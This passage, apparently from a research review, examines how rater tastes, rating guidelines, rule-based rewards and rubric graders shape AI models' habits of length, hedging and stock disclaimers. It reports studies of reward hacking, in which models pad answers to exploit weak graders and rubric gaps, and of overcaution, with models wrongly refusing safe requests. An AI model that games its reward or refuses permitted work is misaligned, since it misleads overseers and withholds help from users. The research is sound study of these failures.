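Voters may prefer longer responses because they value what the extra text contains. If they are instead using length as a shortcut for judging quality, experts should show a weaker preference for it. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 conversations, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgments into two expert sets and two non-expert sets. The preference for length had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for formatting followed the same order, at 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts, and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo.

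The direction of the differences fits the shortcut explanation, and the researchers suggest that non-experts and the AI grader may follow simpler rules of thumb. But experts' preference for length is still more than four-fifths as strong as non-experts'. Either longer answers have real value that explains most of this preference, or experts take the same shortcut. GPT-4 Turbo's score is also evidence against fatigue or haste as the main cause, since neither affects a language model.

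Raters also differ on whether they like lists. Movva and colleagues studied differences between individual raters in Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies its raters by number. Across all raters, using paragraphs instead of bullet points made an answer 48 percentage points less likely to be chosen. But raters disagreed more about this feature than any other, and the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices will favor bullet points for those people too. A developer therefore has some reason to blame the pooling of judgments in this case, as well as the judgments themselves.

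### Doubt loses votes

Raters mostly prefer answers that don't hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined the preference datasets used to train assistants and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, and found that raters overlooked more factual errors in the more assertive ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (ICLR 2025) reported a similar bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

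Later analyses using other methods produced similar results. On Arena, as the table shows, voters favored confident statements and marked down admissions of uncertainty. Movva and colleagues found a larger effect in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost 14 percentage points when the alternative was direct. This is evidence of raters' own tastes because Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The researchers warn that a reward model could learn from such data to avoid any sign of doubt, and note that earlier work found more overconfidence in models trained on HH-RLHF.

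These figures have two limits. The feature in HH-RLHF combines hedging with failing to answer. Someone who asks how to fix a tap and gets back a question, or a remark that it depends, has good reason to prefer the other reply, and that preference may have little to do with words of doubt. Also, none of these analyses isolates the effect of a disclaimer at the end of a complete answer, like the one in the first section's worked example. Such a disclaimer takes nothing away from the answer, and it adds length, which raters tend to like.

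A second limit is that Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness would outweigh everything else. Much reflexive hedging occurs on questions with clear answers, so their results provide little direct evidence about it.

### How a reward model can learn to like hedges

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, study how reward models come to prefer harmful advice, but they also report some evidence on length and hedging from one reward model. They used an open model that its developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its scores correlated with length at 0.34. The difference in its scores for two answers correlated with the difference in their number of hedging words at only 0.07.

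The two figures are not strictly comparable. The hedging figure comes from 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice, and the reward model scored the sound advice much higher every time, which left little room for hedging to affect the result. The length figure may come from other pairs. Still, neither figure suggests that the reward model strongly favored hedging in general.

As a control for their main experiment, Puri and Prakash gave the same model a small amount of extra training on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, in which the politer answer counted as the better one. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedging words and to be 29% longer. After this training, the correlation with hedging on the 799 pairs rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The reward model seems to have learned to favor hedging along with politeness, even though the training was meant to reward only politeness.

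Part of the rise may have another cause, because the training also shrank the average gap between sound and harmful answers from about 37 points to 3, which made every smaller influence more visible. Even so, the result suggests that a guideline could produce hedging without mentioning uncertainty. An instruction to reward a warm or considerate tone could do this if the warmest answers available also hedge.

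### "Rather than"

Some verbal habits, such as frequent use of "rather than", are so specific that probably no one has written a guideline for them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase's frequency in natural language processing papers rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words between 2019 and 2026. Recent GPT models used it even more often when asked to write such papers.

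The researchers looked for a cause in four preference datasets, controlling only for length. In the two datasets that people had rated, an answer with the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen. At 1.37, an answer that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen 58% of the time. In the two datasets that language models had rated, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09. People favored the phrase at least as much as AI graders did, though answers with the phrase may have had other merits.

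In a second test, Zamaraeva and colleagues had four open reward models score 424 sentences containing "rather than", each with and without the "rather than" clause. On average, all four models scored the full sentences higher. When the researchers replaced the clause with a neutral one of the same length, the neutral clause produced between 54% and 70% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from the added length. The rest may come from the contrast or from what the original clause said, but a test with only one replacement can't show which.

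Models did not always pick up the preference found in the data. The researchers also had three successive versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, write papers from the same 91 titles and abstracts. The phrase appeared in 14 papers by the version trained only on example answers, 18 by the version that had also had preference training, and 16 by the final version. The AI grader behind that preference data favored the phrase only slightly, and the papers were short, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a finished model's habits directly from its preference data.

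Tastes may also change once readers learn to recognize a habit. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between two variants of a text, one of which had more of the words that feedback training seems to promote. They chose that variant 52.4% of the time, a slight preference that training could still amplify. When it included "nuanced", however, they chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers suspect that the word had started to stand out.

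Raters compare two answers at a time, so they never experience a phrase the way someone who reads it every day does. Zamaraeva and colleagues think this is why raters accepted "rather than", which looks careful when used once and irritates readers only when repeated. The same could be true of disclaimers. A rater may find one reminder to consult a doctor considerate, but a patient who asks ten questions in an evening may be irritated to see it ten times.

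### Tastes differ by topic

Raters do not always dislike hedging. Movva and colleagues found that raters' views of caution varied by dataset, as these examples show. The numbers are percentage-point changes in a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 |
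| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinion in place of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

PRISM is a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Its raters rewarded answers that set out several views in a neutral tone. They disliked answers that took a side, but less than they disliked answers that declined to engage. Findeis and colleagues found that these raters also favored confident statements, much as Arena's voters did, so they weren't rewarding timid wording. An answer can stay neutral between three positions on abortion and still state confidently what each one holds.

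People therefore want to see several views on some questions, but on others, listing them is the fault that InstructGPT's developers complained of. If a reward model learned from contentious topics that balance is good in general, the assistant could hedge about pumpkins even if raters had no guideline to reward hedging. Developers often mix preference datasets, which makes this more likely. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that single features in HH-RLHF, such as length and refusal, had weak effects, while combinations of features had more influence. A reward model has to learn those combinations to reward caution only where it is appropriate.

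HH-RLHF's raters generally marked down deflection but preferred it when the request was violent or illegal. Arena's voters tended to reward compliance even then. Movva and colleagues found that reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this was clearest, before training a reward model, raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its performance on other tests barely changed. An assistant trained on the original Arena votes would refuse too little, so the cautious refusals of real assistants can't come from tastes like these.

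The preferences raters can express also depend on the answers they are shown. PRISM and Community Alignment both gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different tastes because the answers differed. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and varied in tone and in willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidates under an instruction to reflect diverse values, and they varied more in substance. Similarly, if every medical answer ends with a disclaimer, raters can't choose one without it, so the disclaimer could survive training even if every rater disliked it.

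### Which habits need a guideline

Many of the raters behind these datasets had instructions, so their choices may not reflect only their own tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, told most of their participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses" and to justify their choices in detail, which may have drawn attention to the lists. The link between lists and people's choices was indeed stronger in their experiment than in the training data, though they suggest this is because a list is easier to notice when nothing else varies.

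Arena's voters had no rating guidelines, yet they favored longer answers and more formatting. Raters also favored structured formatting across the datasets that Movva and colleagues compared, which came from different projects with different raters. Raters' own tastes could therefore explain why an assistant writes long answers full of lists, even without a guideline. A guideline could still strengthen those tastes or fail to restrain them, as may have happened with InstructGPT's instruction against rambling. Arena's voters also chose to take part and ask their own questions, so a developer's paid raters may want other things.

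Hedges and disclaimers are harder to explain by raters' own tastes. The groups with the least guidance, on Arena and Reddit, preferred confident or unqualified answers. If an assistant hedges more after training than its starting model did, those tastes are unlikely to be the cause. Written instructions are an obvious possible cause, and the developers' own reports make them more plausible. Other possible causes are politeness that brings hedges with it, balance learned on contentious topics, and reward models that score vague answers higher than people do. There is still a gap in the evidence on appended disclaimers, since no one in these studies asked people to choose between the same answer with and without one.

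AI graders are another possible source of caution in assistants' answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with the votes of Reddit users in forums on academic life and legal advice. The two agreed on only about 30% of pairs, compared with roughly 70% in a broader collection. Reddit users liked answers that encouraged people to act for themselves, while GPT-5.1 tended to favor cautious ones. GPT-5.1's preference for two of the paper's example features was about 16 percentage points stronger than the users'. One of these, a focus on formal legal or medical processes over self-help such as lawsuits or surveillance equipment, looks like caution. The other is detailed advice that goes beyond telling the user to contact the police, which is closer to the opposite of a stock referral.

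## What changes when the instructions or the grader change

Preference data show what raters chose, but not what they would have chosen under different guidelines. To find that out, researchers have to change the instructions and keep the items the same. Several teams have done this, but most asked people to label short texts rather than compare answers from AI assistants.

### Rewording a labeling task

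In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people different versions of a short instruction for two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Some versions changed the answer options, for instance by reversing their order, misspelling them or replacing five labels with a seven-point scale. Others asked for a confidence score, told people to be careful or added a definition of the task. Ten people judged each text under each version, and no one saw more than one version of a task.

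The researchers compared the labels under each version with those under the original instruction, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Five open language models did the same tasks. The average divergence was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for the models, but the human figure probably contains more chance variation, because each text had only ten human labels per version but 100 from each model. For people, the divergence varied little across versions, with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the models.

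Statistical tests still found some shifts. Ratings of offensiveness moved when the researchers reversed the options, changed the labels or the scale, or asked for a confidence score. Emotion labels moved when they misspelled or reworded the options, or asked people to be careful. Adding a definition of the emotion task had no detectable effect, although it was the change most like a rating guideline. The definition may have added little because people already know what an emotion is, whereas raters might not reward humility unless instructed to. Li and colleagues also warn that some participants may have stopped reading the instruction once they knew the task. Raters who work from a long guideline for months could easily do the same.

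An earlier experiment examined how such effects carry into trained models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions. When both questions appeared on one screen, people marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets before starting on offensive language, they marked 33.5%. The one-screen layout needed the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of both kinds. This is consistent with some people settling for the quickest acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing.

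Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout. The classifiers' predictions differed, but on hate speech they differed less than the labels had. Agreement between the majority labels from different layouts was 0.48 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while agreement between the classifiers was 0.75 to 0.84. Each tweet had only three labels per layout, so training probably averaged out much of the noise in the labels.

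### Examples that people copy

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which paid workers wrote questions to test language models. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one phrase pattern, and the same pattern appeared in 60.5% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in the same way, and so did about 59% of the collected questions.

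A match like this could arise because the task itself invites such questions, so the researchers asked ten participants to write questions from two of the sets of instructions, with and without the examples. For a task about the duration of events, 68% of questions began with "how long" when people had seen examples and 38% when they hadn't. For the other task, 32% of questions followed the dominant pattern with examples and 8% without. Ten people is a small sample, but the differences are large.

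The pattern also affected the models. On average, a smaller model trained only on questions with the pattern scored about 25% lower on questions without it, and a larger model scored 8% lower. With the full training data, the gaps shrank to 7% and 3%. These were question-answering models, not assistants, but the raters who write example answers for an assistant do much the same job as these workers. If a guideline's example of a good medical answer ends by referring the user to a doctor, raters may well copy the referral.

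Unlike the experiments so far, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) asked people to choose between two options, as raters of assistants do. The options were stretches of an agent's behavior. In one of its experiments, only the wording of the question changed. One version steered people toward judging how much reward the agent collected, another toward judging how far it fell short of the best possible course, and a control version did neither. A reward learned from the steered choices, using the matching model of preference, led to near-optimal behavior more often than one learned from the control group's choices. Rewording a question can therefore change what a trained system does, at least when the task has a known best answer, though there seldom is one for whether a reply should carry a disclaimer.

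### Judging what assistants write

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of assistant answers from Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The students used two formats. In one, a student rated each answer on its own, from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both answers and chose the better one or neither. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions generic and didn't define "quality".

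A preference derived from a student's two ratings matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the two were opposite, and the remaining mismatches involved a tie in one format. By comparison, two different students who both compared pairs agreed 59% of the time. The format also affected which pairs were contentious, as the most disputed pairs in each format overlapped by only about a quarter. Students did the two tasks at different times, so some might have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same. But the result makes it hard to treat a preference label as a direct measure of what the rater thinks.

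In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers each wrote guidelines for scoring the same kinds of chatbot replies. They all started from the same one-line definitions of three qualities (appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness). Each pair tried to agree on scores as often as possible and made up rules to settle hard cases. For information content, one pair rewarded specific details, while another scored replies by their number of sentences and factual correctness. Two pairs counted only new information in the reply. Two others took the conversation into account, so a short, generic reply could still score well.

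One group wrote a preference for longer answers into its guideline, though such a preference is usually considered a rater shortcut. Raters who pick the longer answer under this guideline are following their instructions. Raters can easily agree on sentence counts, so a developer trying to raise agreement among its raters could end up with a similar rule.

The researchers also gave the guidelines to crowd workers. The table shows agreement for the four guidelines they compared most fully (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

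| Quality | Workers with the same guideline | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The choice of guideline mattered less for appropriateness, which all the groups had understood in much the same way, than for the two vaguer qualities. Even workers with the same guideline agreed rather poorly, so the wording left a lot to individual judgment. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the scores.

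Detailed guidelines also help AI graders. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that language models labeled text substantially better with the full guidelines written for people than with a minimal instruction. This was again a labeling task. For assistants, the most detailed evidence on written rules and AI graders comes from OpenAI.

### Rule-based rewards

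*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that breaks a written policy into simple statements and has an AI grader check each one. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

The policy first sorts requests into three types. The model should answer safe requests, including those that merely sound dangerous. It should decline criminal requests with a brief apology and no lecture, and respond to people who talk of harming themselves with more empathy. For each answer, the grader then estimates the probability that statements such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental" are true. The researchers used short statements because language models judged them more accurately than a whole policy at once. The total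 reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained only on helpfulness ratings in the main experiment. Most of the φ terms are the grader's probabilities, and the rest combine those probabilities into overall grades such as "ideal". Each φ is multiplied by a weight, w. In an invented example, an apology has a weight of 1 and a judgmental tone a weight of −2. A polite refusal with a 0.9 probability of containing an apology and 0.1 of having a judgmental tone gains 0.7 points, while a scolding refusal with 0.9 for both loses 0.9.

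To set the real weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a criminal request, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. A program then adjusted the weights so that better answers scored higher than worse ones, by at least one point where possible. Each type of request has about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

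This method can directly reward a model for including a phrase that the policy asks for. When a user talks of self-harm, the rules list an empathetic apology and encouragement to seek professional help as "required", and a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a trained professional, as "desired". For criminal requests, the rules require an apology but count advice to seek professional help as undesirable. The underlying content policy is presented as a simplified example, not as the one OpenAI uses, but it shows how a developer can ask for a stock disclaimer in one context and discourage similar padding in another.

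### People and an AI grader with the same policy

For comparison, the researchers trained another version on ratings from people who knew the same content and behavior policies and had labeled similar prompts for several months. Under their guidelines, a perfect refusal earned 7 points, a wordy or otherwise flawed one fewer, and an answer with forbidden content 1. The policy was therefore roughly the same for both versions, but who applied it was different. The human ratings had to pass through a reward model, while the grader's judgments went straight into the reward. The two versions also learned from different example answers.

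Researchers on the team then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests wrongly refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of answers without unsafe content and the share of safe requests that the model did not refuse. It weights both equally, so a developer more worried about unsafe answers could still prefer the version trained on human ratings. The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the version trained on human ratings wrongly refused only 4.5%, and the rule-based version 0.5%.

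The history of the human data suggests that the difference in the table comes from how the answers were collected, rather than from people being more cautious than AI graders. The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the test. Raters had written or collected several answers to each prompt. Their instructions asked for variety but didn't specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad answer, and only about a third did. The reward model therefore saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers, even though this data made up only 1% of what it learned from. Mu and colleagues then added refusals as bad examples to all the safe prompts, which produced the version in the table. The policy on what makes a good answer hadn't changed. The gap in the instructions for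 collecting answers had produced far more caution than any rater had asked for.

The same written rules can also produce different habits with different AI graders. The researchers tried graders of four sizes. The smallest judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and wrongful refusals became rarer as grader size increased. In comparisons on safe requests, a worse answer received a higher reward than the ideal one 33% of the time with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest.

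Some stock phrasing appeared under both kinds of grading. The rule-based model answered both printed examples of criminal requests, one for malicious code and one for a bomb, with "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." The model trained on human ratings answered both with "Sorry, but I can't help you with that." A policy that requires only a brief apology allows little variety. The example answers also followed the policy, so they could have had the same effect.

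### A hotline for the wrong country

When instructions leave something open, raters have to decide for themselves. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, raters ranked answers to people who had written about self-harm. Some favored answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers attribute this to underspecified instructions. The raters presumably knew that a caring answer should offer a way to get help, and for an American the hotline is the obvious one.

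This habit may have had sources other than the raters. A model trained only on helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests, also gave the US number when a user asked about suicide. Raters who see the number in several answers may assume that including it is the normal way to respond.

The written rules solved the problem bluntly, by treating the absence of links or other resources as desirable in answers to these conversations. An AI grader can check this easily, and it prevents wrong hotline numbers, but it also discourages correct ones. Requiring a hotline in the user's own country would be closer to what the user needs, but the grader would have to know where the user lives.

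### Preferences made on the spot

The hotline raters probably had a real preference, even if it was a parochial one. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that raters often have no settled preference until someone asks for it. They then build one from whatever considerations come to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. People also give answers to be cooperative when they have no opinion at all. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s, when one study found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated.

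Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical reply to an identical message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 cases to a lack of any opinion, 14 to constructed preferences, four to errors such as careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. The researchers suggest that this answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how common each problem is, and the explanations are their own interpretations.

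The researchers' other main evidence comes from ratings of how harmful a user's request is, rather than how good an answer is. When one person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent half of the raters also rated harm 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. Removing people from a small panel will always change some verdicts, but removing them at random wouldn't be expected to raise the average harm rating, as happened here. Whether a reward model would be better without these raters is still an open question.

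Inattention is an alternative explanation, but the researchers say that the harm dataset excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest judged clear-cut cases sensibly. Better instructions may not fully solve the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that clear protocols made reward models substantially better, but that trained raters following a structured protocol still could not confidently judge some pairs.

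If raters construct many of their preferences, a habit can come from both the guidelines and a shortcut, because the wording of the guidelines helps determine which shortcut raters take. Guidelines list abstract qualities, and a rater in a hurry needs a visible sign of them. Words of doubt are an obvious sign of humility, and length is an obvious sign of a complete answer. An empty reply looks good if the guideline mentions only harmlessness, but it looks bad once the guideline warns against evasion, as Anthropic's later test instructions did.

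Rating guidelines don't explain every habit. Voters on Chatbot Arena favor long, formatted answers without any guideline. But if a guideline's wording suggests a bad cue, a developer should try changing the wording first, because more careful raters may just apply the cue more carefully. It would be better to ask raters whether an answer expresses doubt where an expert would.

### The experiment no one has reported

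The studies above each supply a part of the evidence that would be needed to test this idea on assistants.

| Study | What people or graders judged | What changed | Model trained on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Short texts | Wording and answer options | None |
| Kern and colleagues | Tweets | Layout and order | Classifiers |
| *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | An agent's behavior | Wording of the question | A learned reward |
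| Lee and colleagues | Chatbot replies | Whole guidelines | None |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Assistant answers | Rating format | None |
| Mu and colleagues | Assistant answers | The grader and the route to the reward | Assistants |

None of these teams ran the two-group test proposed earlier for InstructGPT, which would change one sentence in the guidelines and follow its effect through to the trained assistant. Suppose a sentence about humility raises the share of raters who choose an answer with a caveat from 55% to 60%. The rating half of the test would usually need only about 1,500 independent judgments per group to detect this, and more if each rater judges many pairs. Kern and colleagues collected about 9,000 judgments for each layout.

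A five-point difference in preference can have a large effect. In the first section's worked example at β = 0.1, raising the preference from 55% to 60% raises the share of answers with caveats from 28% to 75%.

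## What happens when models are trained on written checklists

In rubric training, an AI grader instead of a human rater checks each answer against a rubric written for that prompt, and the criteria it marks as met add up to the reward. OpenAI's rule-based rewards work similarly but apply one set of rules to each type of request, while a rubric for a single medical question may have 30 items.

When models are trained on written checklists, rater fatigue, haste and personal taste for bulleted lists can't affect the scores. If the trained model still pads its answers and adds disclaimers, the cause must be the text of the criteria, the grader's mistakes, the formula that turns the grader's verdicts into a score, or habits the model already had.

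### How a checklist becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something a good answer should have and negative for a fault. The grader sets g to 1 if the answer fits the description and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria

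Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause of a headache, 3 for advising the user to see a doctor, and 2 for making no false statements. An answer that names the cause but makes a false statement and doesn't mention a doctor scores 5/10, the same as an answer that says nothing false and recommends a doctor but never names the cause.

During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in this study), and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 explain the headache equally well but only three mention a doctor, those three earn above-average rewards and become more likely, whether or not this user needed the advice.

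Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts, and separately on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection in which language models wrote the criteria, so the results apply more to written checklists in general than to any developer's own guidelines.

### Mistakes by the grader

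The researchers trained one version of the model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. For reference, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against the same criteria. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader's verdicts matched the panel majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader's matched on 92% in both fields.

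Even when a grader errs on only one criterion in six, training pushes the model toward answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

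The 53,447 errors fell into three groups of similar size. Graders gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36%), counted things the answer had merely implied (35%), or accepted a related topic or claim in place of the right one (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. These shortcuts resemble a hurried rater's, and they give more chances of credit to an answer that touches briefly on many topics.

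That may help explain why answers grew more with the weak grader. In medicine, they reached 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. In science, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. Better grading went with less padding, but much of the growth remained.

### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a strong grader would solve the problem, as it would if grading errors were the only cause. They had the three reference models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

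The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. (The changes come from unrounded scores.)

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

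The judges without the rubric still had instructions to treat padding as a fault, count false claims, and score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The disagreement is therefore between two written standards, which the same three models applied to the same answers.

This makes the result more useful for judging how much wording matters, because changing the text reversed the verdict on most prompts with the same grader. The format also changed, from a list of yes-or-no verdicts to ratings of whole answers, so the reversal can't be attributed to the wording alone. Also, no person judged these pairs.

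### What the criteria reward

The researchers had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts to see what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that penalize errors or other faults carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The next table shows how often the medical model met each kind of criterion.

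| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Disclaimer or safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids an unwanted feature | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
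| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Scores on the disclaimer criteria rose the most. These criteria carry about a twelfth of the weight but account for about a fifth of the rise in the total score, calculated by multiplying weight by improvement. A typical one says that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A model can satisfy it on any medical question with one stock sentence, whereas a criterion about blood volume in pregnancy requires knowledge of that subject.

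This is unusually direct evidence that written criteria can produce stock disclaimers. The criteria required disclaimers, a competent grader checked for them, and the trained model added them, with no human taste involved. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report a training run without the disclaimer criteria, which would show how many disclaimers the model would have added anyway.

They suggest that the imbalance arises because a checklist's author can list the facts and warnings a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or beside the point. Training then leads the model to add material, because additions earn reward. On prompts where the model met more of the inclusion criteria, its answers also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the fault criteria showed no such link. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning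 for Language Models* (2026) also describes models padding their answers with filler to satisfy criteria about completeness.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not train a model on a more balanced rubric, and they trained each version only once. The imbalance is a plausible cause of the longer, less accurate answers, but another feature of the method could also produce them.

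### Making up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes it to scoring answers by a weighted sum of the criteria, which lets points on one criterion make up for points lost on another. For example, an answer that doesn't say to take a sick baby to hospital loses a few points, but it can regain them with reminders about fluids and rest.

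For example, suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Three cover the emergency by requiring the answer to tell the user to call an ambulance, explain why the symptoms are dangerous, and say what to do while waiting. The other seven are easy reminders about things like diet, exercise and regular checkups. An answer that meets only the three emergency criteria scores 0.3, while one that misses the emergency but includes six of the reminders scores 0.6.

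Now suppose the three emergency criteria form one group, and the reminders are split into a group of four and a group of three. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria if it meets all of them, and nothing otherwise. Answer A meets all the emergency criteria and still scores 0.3. Answer B misses one reminder, so it earns nothing for the group containing that reminder. It scores 0.3 if the missing reminder is in the group of four, and 0.4 if it is in the group of three.

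| | Weighted sum | Groups that must be complete | Zero if an essential criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0 |

Grouping removes most or all of B's lead but never puts A ahead, because the group scores are still added together. The last column uses a stricter rule from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails any criterion marked as essential. A wins under that rule, but someone first has to decide which criteria are essential.

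Grouping also changes what the model gains from each addition. Under the weighted sum, every reminder is worth 0.1. With groups, a reminder is worth nothing unless it completes its group, in which case it is worth 0.3 or 0.4. This discourages scattered extras, but it can leave the model with little to learn from. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing description, all the rewards were identical in about two thirds of the batches, so the rewards in those batches didn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

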